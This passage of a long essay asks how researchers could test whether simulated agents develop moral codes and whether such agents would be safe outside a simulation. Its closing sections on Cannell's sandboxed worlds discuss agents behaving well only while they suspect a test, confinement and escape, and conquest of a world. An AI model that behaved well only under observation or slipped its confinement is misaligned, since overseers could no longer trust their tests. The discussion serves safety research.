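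| A reasoned code | Stop sanctions, present new cases and remove the reason for a rule | Whether conduct follows the reason, and what agents tell each other about it | Rules lapse when enforcement stops, or survive after losing their point |

### Removing sanctions and raising the price

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a shopper who wants a book that is too expensive. The shopkeeper is busy and there are no cameras, but an honest person still won't steal it. An investigator can recreate this situation by hiding an agent from its neighbours, after first checking that the agent knows when it is hidden. For instance, it might store food only when no thief can see. Köster and colleagues tested the berry taboo in an empty room without this check.

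Another version of the test stops all sanctions but lets the agents keep learning. Continued obedience is then weaker evidence of a moral code than it seems, because an agent that never breaks the rule never finds out that the punishment has ended. The investigator should therefore let it watch others break the rule without consequences. A non-social comparison also helps, such as a patch of ground that used to hurt anyone who stepped on it but no longer does. If agents start attacking drinkers about as quickly as they return to the patch, they were probably sparing drinkers only out of learned caution.

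Increasing the gain from breaking a rule shows how much the rule matters to the agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents take fruit from a neighbour's store only when it is worth more than 9 units of food, and that thieves lose 6 units on average through punishment. If hidden agents take it whenever it is worth more than 3 units, deterrence accounts for 6 of the 9 and the rule itself is worth 3 to them. If they take it whenever it is worth anything, they don't value the rule at all. A moral code doesn't have to hold however large the gain, since most people's honesty has a limit too.

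Regard for others is hard to measure from behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats altruism as the weight an agent gives to others' rewards alongside its own, and tries to infer that weight from the agent's actions. This inference has limits like those of inverse reinforcement learning, where several reward functions can explain the same actions. An agent that drops food beside a hungry neighbour may want the neighbour to eat, or it may dislike carrying things. Observing the agent in different company helps, because an agent that dislikes carrying things will also drop food where nobody can eat it.

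### New cases, powerless agents and bystanders

Suppose agents don't attack others that are drinking at the shore. An investigator could add mud, which the agents have never seen, and let some of them get stuck in it. A stuck agent is as defenceless as a drinker but isn't drinking. If the others spare it, their rule seems to protect helpless agents in general, and if they attack it, the rule may protect only drinkers. But agents may spare it because they hesitate over anything unfamiliar, so the test also needs a new case in which the rule would permit an attack. If they spare everyone in both cases, that would count against the claim that they had extended a rule.

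To test how residents treat powerless agents, the investigator adds newcomers that cannot fight, carry food or remember anyone, and that leave after one meeting. Residents must be able to recognise that these newcomers are powerless, which they could show by never choosing one as a hunting partner. If a resident then gives a newcomer food it could have used itself, and no one else is watching, that would be good evidence of regard for the newcomer. If others are watching, the resident might be generous in order to attract partners.

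Third-party punishment can also serve the punisher's own interests. In a test, the punisher should be unrelated to the victim, lose something by punishing and gain nothing directly, not even the offender's food. Even then, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) suggests that condemning others can benefit the condemner by deterring people from wronging them, bringing opportunities to cooperate, and protecting them from punishment for staying silent. Agents that punish only when watched may still have a norm, but they have not shown that they care about the victim.

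### Looking inside the agents

Researchers can't be sure of an agent's motives from its behaviour, so they also examine what its network represents. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict some fact from the activity inside a network. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), a linear probe could predict which landmark another agent would end up at. It could not do so from the raw observations, which suggests that the network had computed the answer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same comparison between network activity and raw observations for an agent that pushes boxes. Researchers could look for a representation of others' welfare by training a probe to predict how close a neighbour is to starving.

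A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) therefore adds a causal test, in which researchers edit the network's activity and count how often its actions change to match. In a sealed world, they could edit "this neighbour is well fed" into "this neighbour is starving". A caring agent should then hand over food. An extortionist also needs to know who is desperate, so the edit might make it raise its demands instead. The two agents could represent the neighbour's hunger identically and differ only in how they act on it.

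Designers can also build a representation of a neighbour's welfare into an agent. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a fixed component turns each agent's internal state into a visible expression, and agents learn to read a partner's expression by first learning to read their own. Agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) use a model of their own reward to estimate one another's rewards, which they do not see. If researchers found a representation of a neighbour's welfare in either kind of agent, it would mainly reflect what the designers intended.

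A study of language models shows how easily researchers could mislabel what they find. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) identified the attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier words, that changed 14 models' answers to moral prompts. On a separate set of scenarios, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. But the heads were about as important for judgements about rudeness, imprudence, ugliness and bad reasoning. Their share of the effect on moral judgements was 1.00 times their share of the effect on these other judgements when the prompt included the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. Another set of components that had seemed to represent morality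 mostly detected the word "morally".

Researchers looking for concern inside simulated agents need similar comparisons, because a signal that seems to represent a neighbour's hunger might instead track the neighbour's size, its distance or anything else that matters to the agent. Liga and colleagues also found that components look more specific when researchers test them on the same examples used to select them, so the final test should use new examples.

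### Cross-fostering

Biologists separate inheritance from upbringing by giving young animals to foster parents. An investigator can do the same with two simulated worlds that have different rules, by moving newborn agents from world A to world B before they have learned anything. The rules are cultural if the agents adopt B's, and built in or inherited if they keep A's.

The table below uses invented figures to show how often adults take food they find beside a sleeping neighbour, depending on where they were born and where they grew up. Agents in A usually leave the food, while those in B usually take it.

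| | Raised in A | Raised in B |
|---|---|---|
| Born in A | 10% | 66% |
| Born in B | 24% | 80% |

The two native groups differ by 70 percentage points. Growing up in B instead of A adds 56 points for either group, and being born in B adds 14, so upbringing explains four fifths of the difference. If the rule had been entirely cultural, agents born in A and raised in B would have taken the food 80% of the time, compared with 10% if it had been entirely inherited. Bejjani and colleagues' agents cannot learn, so they would show the inherited pattern for any behaviour.

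However, newborns raised in B are exposed to its landscape as well as its residents. Food may be scarcer there, so they could learn to take it without anyone's example. To check, the investigator can fill a copy of B's landscape with adults from A, switch off the adults' learning so that they keep their habits, and raise newborns from A among them. If the newborns still take the food, they are learning from the landscape.

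Moving an agent to another world can also disrupt its behavior, even if the rule stays the same. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* reports that agents trained together adapt so closely to their partners that they do badly with strangers. Some newborns should therefore be moved between two worlds with the same rule, to measure the effect of the move alone.

Even complete adoption of B's rule would not show whether agents inherit a readiness to learn rules. Testing newborns from a third world, where nobody has ever enforced a rule, could help settle this. If they learn B's rule as quickly as B's own newborns, general learning ability is probably enough, as Heyes would expect. If they learn rules more slowly but other things equally well, that would be evidence for an inherited norm psychology.

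### Moral rules and conventions

Culturally learned rules need not be moral. The best-known test for telling moral rules from conventions is Turiel's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. His experiments presented children with a transgression, such as pushing a child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asked whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it or in other places and times, and why. Children typically said that hitting was wrong regardless of permission or place because it caused harm, but that the rule about pyjamas depended on the school. Most made this distinction by their fourth birthday, although Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had earlier thought that young children saw all rules as imposed by adults.

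Turiel's followers do not use punishment to tell the two apart, because people punish breaches of both. Watching who punishes whom in a simulation will therefore not show whether a rule is moral. The test could be adapted for agents as follows:

1. Choose two rules that the agents enforce equally often and equally harshly. One should protect others from harm, such as a rule against attacking drinkers, and the other should be a harmless taboo.
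2. Use unrelated rules to teach the agents a signal from a dominant agent that suspends a rule and its penalties. Then give the signal for each of the two rules.
3. Take the agents to a place where the residents follow neither rule.
4. Compare how far each rule lapses.

Agents that eat the taboo food but still spare agents that are drinking would be making something like Turiel's distinction between conventions and moral rules. If they stop following both rules equally, that is evidence against their making this distinction. The drinkers must be unable to fight back, because otherwise agents could be sparing them out of fear of injury. Köster and colleagues' two taboos would not work for this test, because their poisonous berry hurts only the agent that eats it. Agents would need a language to answer Turiel's last question, which is about reasons.

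People may not pass this test themselves. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that earlier studies had used only schoolyard harms. They asked 1,635 adults online about a wider range of harms, with each person judging two versions of one scenario.

| Act | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
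| A teacher spanks a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| A sergeant physically abuses trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| An officer whips a sailor | 22% | 6% |

Many participants also said that whipping a drunken sailor was acceptable 300 years ago but not in 2004. Kelly and colleagues concluded that harmful acts do not reliably produce the pattern Turiel described. The participants were volunteers, and the order of the two versions affected the answers in most scenarios, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Most participants still rejected spanking and whipping when an authority allowed them. In *On the Morality of Harm*, Stich, Fessler and Kelly later defended the argument against published criticism.

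Fessler and colleagues asked 237 adults in seven societies, five of them small-scale, about acts such as theft, wife-beating and rape. In all seven, people judged the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had a reliable effect in four. Ratings were on a five-point scale of severity, so people who judged an act less bad may still have judged it wrong. Agents should not have to be less parochial than people, so a test should measure how much each rule weakens, without requiring that the moral one never does. Agents that treated both rules alike could still have a moral code in the sense used here, though they would show no sign of separating it from their other customs.

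### Counting worlds

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 agents in one world feed powerless newcomers. They are not 900 separate pieces of evidence that such worlds produce kindness, because they share ancestors and have learned from each other. One early accident could explain them all. If there are k worlds with m agents each, and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same world, the number of effectively independent observations is roughly

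km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten worlds of 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 20 independent observations. Increasing each population to 60,000 still gives about 20, whereas doubling the number of worlds gives about 40. If the agents within each world all behave alike, ρ is 1 and ten worlds give exactly ten observations. The unit of evidence for claims about how codes arise is therefore the independent world, meaning one that has its own random founders and exchanges no agents with the others. Copies of one saved population are not independent, because they share the same history up to the point of copying.

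The number of worlds limits what a failure can show. If a code arises in a proportion p of worlds, the chance of finding none in n worlds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula given in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*. For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples above 30. The same reasoning gives a lower limit when a code appears in every world.

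| Independent worlds | If none has the code, its rate could be as high as | If all have it, its rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97.0% |

One run can show that a code is possible, if the agents pass the tests, but it gives almost no evidence of how often one would arise. This limit applies to the Emergence AI towns, each of which has a single published run. Twenty runs can separate a usual outcome from an unusual one. If no code arose in a hundred worlds, that would show that codes are rare under those conditions, but not that they never arise. Researchers need 59 worlds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens in 5% of worlds. Bejjani and colleagues' four runs per condition are few by this standard. Inland foraging never evolved without a compass in their 512-square world, but the true rate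 there could be as high as 53%.

These limits assume that researchers would recognise any code that emerged. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no harm from a treatment to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. If the tests miss half of all real codes, finding none in a hundred worlds only limits the share of worlds that develop one to at most about 6%. Runs that stop after a thousand generations will also miss any code that takes a million to form.

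### False positives

A stable strategy can look like a moral principle. For example, tit-for-tat players may repay kindness only because they expect to meet again. An investigator can test this by letting agents learn a signal that means "this is our last meeting", then checking whether they still return favours after it appears.

Agents that an observer describes as "mourning" might be standing beside bodies because bodies contain food. The observer can test the description by choosing a new situation, such as a body with no food in it, and writing down what the moral description and the simplest mechanical description each predict before running the simulation. If both predict the agents' behavior equally well, the moral description adds nothing to the mechanical one.

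Striking runs are the hardest to guard against, because even an honest search will find some by chance. If a world without a code has a 5% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has a 26% chance of passing at least one. Besides publishing the results from every world, researchers should decide in advance which tests a world must pass. They should then repeat the whole experiment with new founders, because they can't use a world they chose for its promising result to confirm that result.

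## Which moral code to expect

A population could pass all these tests and still have a code that people would find strange or appalling. If the content of a moral code comes from a creature's way of life, agents that breed and feed differently from humans will probably value different things. But if social life poses the same problems everywhere, or if reasoning leads everyone towards the same conclusions, separate populations should develop at least some of the same rules.

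### Bees, lions and bonobos

In *Descent of Man*, Darwin did not expect every intelligent social animal to acquire the human moral sense. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. They would still have a conscience, but it would approve of the killing.

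The writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that this would reverse the principles of social duty. In a later edition, Darwin replied that she had overlooked why bees have these instincts, which is that they benefit the community. The bees' rules would serve the hive, so they would be a moral code in the descriptive sense.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street makes a similar point with other animals. She suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that they ought to kill offspring that were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If humans had evolved more like bonobos, they would feel that all kinds of circumstances called for sex with all kinds of partners. Street also reverses some common human judgements. Most people think that someone who has treated them well deserves good treatment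 in return. It is logically possible to think that such a person deserves harm, but hardly anyone does, and creatures that did would have lost their allies.

In Street's account, selection shaped tendencies simpler than moral judgements, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks. These tendencies influenced the judgements people made once they could reflect and talk, but Street does not claim that people inherit the judgements themselves. Her account is causal, so a simulation could test it by changing how the agents reproduce.

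### Whether evolved values could be true

Street argues mainly against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right regardless of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. She argues that realists cannot explain how these independent truths relate to the natural selection that shaped human values.

A realist could say that they are unrelated. In that case, she replies, relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by coincidence. Reflection would not solve the problem, because people can only test some of their values against others, and if selection distorted all of them, the values they use for testing are distorted too.

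Alternatively, a realist could say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks a simpler explanation is better. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants. Adding that the judgement was true explains nothing more. Recognising a fire helps an animal because fires burn, but it is unclear how failing to recognise a moral truth would hurt it. The tracking account also does not easily explain the deep human tendency to favour one's own group. Many people now think that outsiders do not deserve worse treatment, so it is hard for realists to say that the tendency evolved because it was correct.

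Street concludes that value depends on valuing. Living things began to value what helped them survive, and nothing was valuable before they did. Realists have several replies:

- **Selection could track moral truth.** Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Some realists also identify moral facts with ordinary natural facts, which our ancestors could have perceived. Street answers that this only moves the problem, because people still have to judge which natural facts are the moral ones, and selection has influenced that judgement as well.
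- **The match need not be a lucky accident.** Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have a tenable position whether a certain normative claim is true or false. Suppose the claim is that pleasure is usually good. If it is true, creatures that evolved to enjoy and value what kept them alive ended up with some true beliefs, even though selection never tracked the truth. If it is false, people are badly mistaken about value, and realists should simply accept this.
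- **The argument proves too much.** *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response, which is that the same reasoning would make it depend on our attitudes what we have reason to believe, as well as what we have reason to do. Critics consider that absurd. Street says in a note that she thinks her argument does extend to reasons for belief.

Skarsaune's reply may satisfy someone who is already confident that pleasure is good, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree. A philosopher among the hive-bees could defend the killing of brothers in the same way. Realists can also accept most of Street's account of how values evolved. Even if moral truths exist, agents in a sealed world might not discover them.

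### Problems that most societies share

Moral codes could converge without any such truths if societies keep facing the same problems. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) propose that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They use game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predict that people everywhere will consider them good. The last column of the table adds what a simulated world would need for each problem to arise.

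| Problem | What people should consider good | What a simulation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Family loyalty | Relatives that live close together or recognise each other |
| Acting together | Loyalty to the group | Tasks that succeed only if agents coordinate |
| Exchanging favours | Reciprocity | Repeated meetings and memory |
| Settling contests | Bravery, and respect for superiors | Costly fights and visible signs of strength |
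| Dividing a resource | Fairness | Food that agents can split |
| Holding a resource | Respect for property | Things that an agent can keep or guard |

Contests account for two of the seven. If rivals can see who would win a fight, the stronger can display its strength and the weaker can give way, so both avoid injury.

To test the prediction, the team searched a large archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies. They chose 60 societies from six regions of the world, each with at least 1,200 pages in the archive and a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two team members read every paragraph and noted whether it described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant.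 The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

The team found 962 moral judgements of the behaviours in 761 paragraphs. All but one were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. According to seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property. On average, the team found 4.4 of the seven values in each society. Fairness appeared in the fewest societies. All seven values appeared in every region except Central America, where the team had no data on fairness.

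In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to another 196 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies. This method covers far more text, but it is better at detecting that an ethnographer discussed theft than at showing what the society thought of it.

The almost perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the instructions, any mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval. The team treated a value's absence from a society's paragraphs as missing information, so a society indifferent to that value could not count against the theory. The readers also agreed poorly about fairness at first, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, mainly because the third reader had counted sharing of any kind as fairness. *Gods are watching and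 so what?*, a study of religious belief, warns that databases built from ethnographies often have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples.

Neighbouring or related societies may also share a value because one copied it from the other or both inherited it. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and the 60-society sample was chosen to reduce it. But all human societies share a common ancestry, however they are sampled, so the 60 societies are in one respect a single case when used to predict what a different kind of creature would value.

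Another objection is that the theory leaves out morality that has little to do with cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises it for neglecting disgust and ideas of purity. Curry and colleagues reply that purity has no established connection to cooperation and predict that it will not form a separate moral domain. Their survey could not test this because the readers looked only for the seven behaviours. The remaining 2,699 paragraphs, 78% of the total, may include many rules about food, sex or the dead.

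The theory is also easy to fit to awkward cases. Curry and colleagues say that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with some greater form of cooperation, and they explain the Chuuk thief as an example of respect for strength overriding respect for property. Darwin's bees could be explained the same way, as loyalty to the hive overriding loyalty to brothers. So a population that killed its brothers and one that looked after them could both confirm the theory.

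The most useful part of the theory for a simulation is its link between each value and a problem. Agents that never meet twice should not develop reciprocity. Equal sharing should appear where rivals are about equally strong, because game theory predicts that unequal bargainers will divide things unequally. A designer could check these predictions separately. None of them implies that agents would have a reason to protect anyone too weak to bargain, which is the same limit that reciprocity has.

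### Whether reasoning would bring codes together

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had a different objection to Darwin's bee example. "A superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution," he wrote, suggesting that intelligent creatures would improve on the morality their instincts gave them. Darwin doubted this and pointed to human societies that, he believed, dealt with the same problem through female infanticide.

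Deutsch would probably side with Sidgwick. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that moral knowledge is objective and grows as scientific knowledge does, by conjecture and criticism. He accepts that facts alone cannot prove a moral rule, but thinks they can undermine the explanation behind it. In his example, a bestselling book by an enslaved American would not have logically refuted the claim that Providence intended black people to be slaves, but it might have destroyed the explanation that made the claim plausible to many people. Similarly, talking bees might justify killing their brothers by saying that males never bring in food. If one bee then saw a male bringing in food, the bees would have to find a new justification or reconsider the rule.

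If Deutsch is right, populations could start with very different codes and still move closer together, provided they let their members criticise the rules. Street's argument about reflection directly challenges this. The talking bees can discover that males are useful, but they must already value usefulness to conclude that they should spare them. Deutsch could answer that science also began with poor theories and improved them. Street anticipates this comparison in a note, and replies that people's starting beliefs about fires and predators need not have been mostly wrong, because ancestors who misjudged such things died. The two views disagree about whether moral criticism has any comparable check.

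Kantian philosophers look for agreement in what it takes to be an agent at all. Korsgaard argues roughly as follows:

1. An agent that can reflect on its impulses does not simply act on them. It has to decide whether an impulse gives it a reason to act.
2. When it treats its own reasons as worth acting on, it values itself as a being that acts for reasons.
3. Other agents also act for reasons, so it must value them too.

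If the argument works, it applies to a reflective bee or computer program as much as to a person. Most critics object to the third step. An agent that needs food and freedom to act has a reason to protect its own, but consistency does not obviously require it to protect a rival's. Korsgaard responds that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public and cannot belong to one agent alone. This will not convince someone who thinks reasons can be private.

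The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds the opposing view, the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. AlphaZero is a small example, since reversing one sign in its training would have reversed its aim without changing its ability to learn. On this view, greater intelligence would help the bees kill their brothers more efficiently but would not in itself make them stop.

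The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Evolution clearly does not produce goals at random, and the thesis is compatible with that and with everything Curry and colleagues found. It is even compatible with moral realism, if an agent can know what is right without caring about it. It conflicts with the stronger Kantian claim that any sufficiently rational agent must be moved by the moral reasons it recognises, and with any version of Deutsch's view in which better understanding guarantees better aims.

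### What a simulation could settle

If agents in a hundred separate worlds all came to condemn theft, they might have reasoned their way to a moral truth, but more likely all the worlds had food worth storing and owners who could fight for it. If the worlds instead produced a hundred different codes, there might be no moral truth for them to agree on, or the agents might be at an early stage and would agree after another million generations. We can't tell which explanation is right just by counting how many worlds agree.

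A better experiment would vary the conditions independently. Three of them matter most to the theories discussed here, and each could have two settings.

| Condition | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Every adult can breed | One female breeds and her other daughters work for her, as in a hive |
| Scarcity | There is usually enough food | Famines are frequent |
| Interdependence | An agent can feed itself | Most food takes two agents to obtain |

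These settings can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. With 20 independent worlds of each kind, researchers would need 160 worlds and could compare the 80 with famines against the 80 without. Testing all eight combinations also reveals effects that depend on more than one condition. For example, agents might kill their brothers only if they live in hives and also face famine, when idle males eat food that the workers need. Researchers who started from a well-fed population of ordinary families and changed one condition at a time would miss this effect.

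The following results are invented, but they show what the pattern could reveal.

| Rule | Where it appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spare your siblings | Mostly where every adult can breed | The way agents reproduce |
| Divide a joint catch | Mostly where food takes two agents | The need for partners |
| Never eat blue berries | In a few worlds of every kind | An accident that enforcement preserved, since punishment can stabilise almost any rule |
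| Spare the powerless | In nearly all worlds of every kind | Something that all the worlds have in common, or reasoning |

The last row would be the most interesting and the hardest to interpret, because all 160 worlds would share a designer, the same basic physics and perhaps the same type of neural network. The finches' songs converged because the birds had similar brains, and a moral rule might converge for a similar reason. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different kinds of network and with worlds designed by other people.

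To test whether reasoning influences moral codes, researchers could let agents discuss their rules in half of the worlds but not in the other half. They should then track the codes over many generations. If Deutsch is right, codes should become more alike where agents can argue, even between worlds that pose different problems. If codes depend only on the problems, discussion might help agents find a solution sooner, but the codes of hive worlds and family worlds should stay different. Tracking the codes also helps with the problem of immaturity, because researchers can tell codes that are still converging from codes that have settled far apart.

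Nobody has run such an experiment, and no sealed world yet has agents that can discuss their rules.

Even a perfect experiment would not settle the whole dispute. Korsgaard's argument is about what agents are committed to, and agents may fail to notice their commitments. One highly intelligent agent with a monstrous goal would confirm the orthogonality thesis, but finding only kind populations would not refute it, since such an agent could still be possible. If all the agents agreed on a code, realists could say that they had found the truth, and Street could say that their ways of valuing had enough in common. The experiment could show which conditions change a code and whether argument brings codes together, but not whether any code is correct.

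### Evolved values as a guide for AI

People who want AI systems to act on human values face a version of Street's problem, because evolution shaped those values too. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave them a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Some of these arguments target all moral values, while others target particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species.

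Dale and Saad point out that an AI system might find these arguments persuasive whether or not they succeed. If it had never encountered them in training, it could change its values when it encountered them later. A system that learned to accept all of them might quickly abandon values that people wanted it to keep. An AI that cares where values come from would also notice that people had deliberately shaped its own. Adopting Street's view would not remove the difficulty, since values that depend on human attitudes could still be ones that informed people would reject.

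Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little, and that people should be able to correct them. A system that is slow to accept a sound argument can usually improve later, whereas a powerful system that accepts a bad one could cause a catastrophe. To make sudden changes less likely, they suggest a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In their proposed test, three copies of a language model would be given an argument that premature death is not really bad. They would then vote on whether to kill a person, who is in fact imaginary, in return for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would prevent it. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this approach suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, so it would not work for driving on a motorway. Copies of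 one model may also be less independent than their different assigned outlooks make them appear.

Emergent Machine Ethics, associated with the Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, is a proposal to study how AI systems could develop an ethics by interacting with each other, without people having to specify one in advance. This might avoid copying some human prejudices. But if the machines kept whichever rules helped their own community to thrive, their code would have the same kind of origin as human morality, and debunking arguments would apply equally to both. The code's content would also depend on how the machines reproduced, what they competed for and whom they needed, and people would choose most of those conditions.

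## Whether agents raised in simulation would be safe outside it

Jacob Cannell has argued since 2010 that simulations could reveal in advance how a machine would treat people. He would raise agents in artificial societies, find out which designs produce altruists, and use only those designs in the real world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has asked whether people might do well to hand the future to a civilisation that evolved in a simulation. Both ideas depend on whether good conduct in a simulation predicts good conduct outside it.

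### Cannell's test worlds

In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), Cannell proposed raising a community of AIs in a simulated world, where they would believe they were human. He expected them to be friendly to people because they would think like people. The operators could pause the simulation, rewind it and listen to any agent's inner monologue. They might eventually "promote" the most ethical agents out of the simulation.

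By 2022, when Cannell published *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, the simulation had become mainly a way to test designs. Agents would normally live and die in their simulated world, and often only their scores would leave it. If a design did well in many simulated worlds, its developers would train a new agent of the same design in the real world.

An agent would score well if it steered the world toward the outcomes other agents would bring about if they could. Human judges would watch how agents acted when their interests conflicted with those of others, and could also inspect the agents' thoughts. The agents would never see their scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. Each design would need many tests, because agents that are selfish when young may become altruistic as adults.

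The worlds would have primitive technology, and the agents in them would have no concept of a computer or a simulation. Otherwise an agent might guess that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over. Cannell thinks that even a very capable agent would pose little danger in such a world, because ability achieves little without accumulated knowledge. If Einstein had been raised in a village in 400 BCE, he would probably have become a farmer. Magic would stand in for technology, and agents could work out its rules much as scientists work out the laws of physics. It could include an equivalent of nuclear weapons, so that researchers could see how agents handled dangerous powers.

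In the hardest test, one agent wins decisive power over its world. It can either bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, which requires its own death, or rule forever while they stay dead. Cannell sees this as a stand-in for the decision a powerful AI might one day make about humanity.

The choice leaves out a ruler that keeps everyone alive and comfortable but makes all their decisions for them. Cannell's second measure could detect such a ruler. Researchers would copy the losing agents out of several finished worlds, let them look around each world, and ask which one they wanted to live in. An agent that conquered its world would be judged by what it did next, not by the conquest itself. When a reviewer suggested that the tests would separate helpful agents from conquerors, Cannell replied that a fully altruistic agent might conquer its world to stop a worse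 one from doing so.

The plan depends on agents staying inside the simulation until someone lets them out, but critics doubt that people could reliably confine a system much more intelligent than themselves.

### How selfish agents would become altruists

Cannell's agents would start out selfish and change as they grew up:

1. Curiosity and empowerment drive a young agent. They help it learn before it has any more specific goal, because knowledge and options are useful for almost anything.
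2. It learns to predict the agents around it, and to do this well it has to work out what they want.
3. A mechanism in its design connects what it has learned about others' wants to its own goals.
4. By adulthood, it mainly pursues what is good for others.

The third step is the hardest, because nobody knows in advance where in the network the knowledge of others' wants will form. Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem. Babies are born with a crude face detector that responds to little more than two eyes and a mouth. Real faces trigger it more than other objects do, so its activity correlates with that of the much better face-recognition circuits that develop later. The brain can use this correlation to find those circuits and connect to them. Crude detectors for smiles, cries and tones of voice could likewise help the brain find its more sophisticated knowledge of what others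 feel.

As a shortcut, engineers could train some agents, find the circuit that represents others' wants, and build a trimmed copy into the next agents. But they would have to be sure they had found the right circuit, and the components of language models that seemed specifically moral turned out to serve judgements about rudeness and ugliness too. Timing also matters, because an agent that becomes altruistic too early may never learn enough about others to help them, and one that becomes so too late may already be powerful and selfish.

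Cannell would probably have agents increase others' empowerment instead of working out their exact values, since more options help with most goals. But people sometimes give up options on purpose, as when they make a binding promise, and an agent that maximised their options would have a reason to interfere. The reviewer was willing to believe that empowerment covers more than 95% of human activity, but did not think this was quite enough to guarantee that such an agent would help.

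Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, puts more weight on innate social drives. In his account, much of the human brain learns from scratch, while older parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply something like a reward function. Compassion and the desire for approval start with drives in these older parts. Culture strongly influences how people seek approval, but it does not create the desire for it. An AI without such drives would therefore not become kind just by growing up in a kind family. It might learn what upsets people and use this against them, as some psychopaths do.

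Byrnes suggests working out how human social drives operate and building versions of them into an AI's reward function. Cannell also relies on innate circuits, but mainly to point the learning system to what it has already learned about others. If Byrnes is right, designers could use a test world to discover that an agent lacked the necessary drives, but they could not supply those drives by raising it better there. They would have to write them in or let them evolve. The reviewer worried about relying on evolution, because it may have taken half a billion years to find the genetic nudges that make animals care for each other, and searching for them through simulations could take too much computation.

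### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

In 2010, Cannell considered ruling some worlds through an openly active god that would perform miracles, issue ethical decrees, and promise heaven to agents that pleased it and hell to those that didn't. By 2022, he thought belief in divine judgement would make the tests much harder to interpret, because an agent that expects judgement has a selfish reason to be good.

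Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that generosity will earn it 1,000 units of reward after death. The expected reward is 10 units, so it will give away anything it values at less than that, even if it cares about nobody. If it later stops believing in the reward, it will have no reason to keep giving. Judges could look for this motive in its thoughts, but Cannell expects that examining every important decision this closely would take too many resources.

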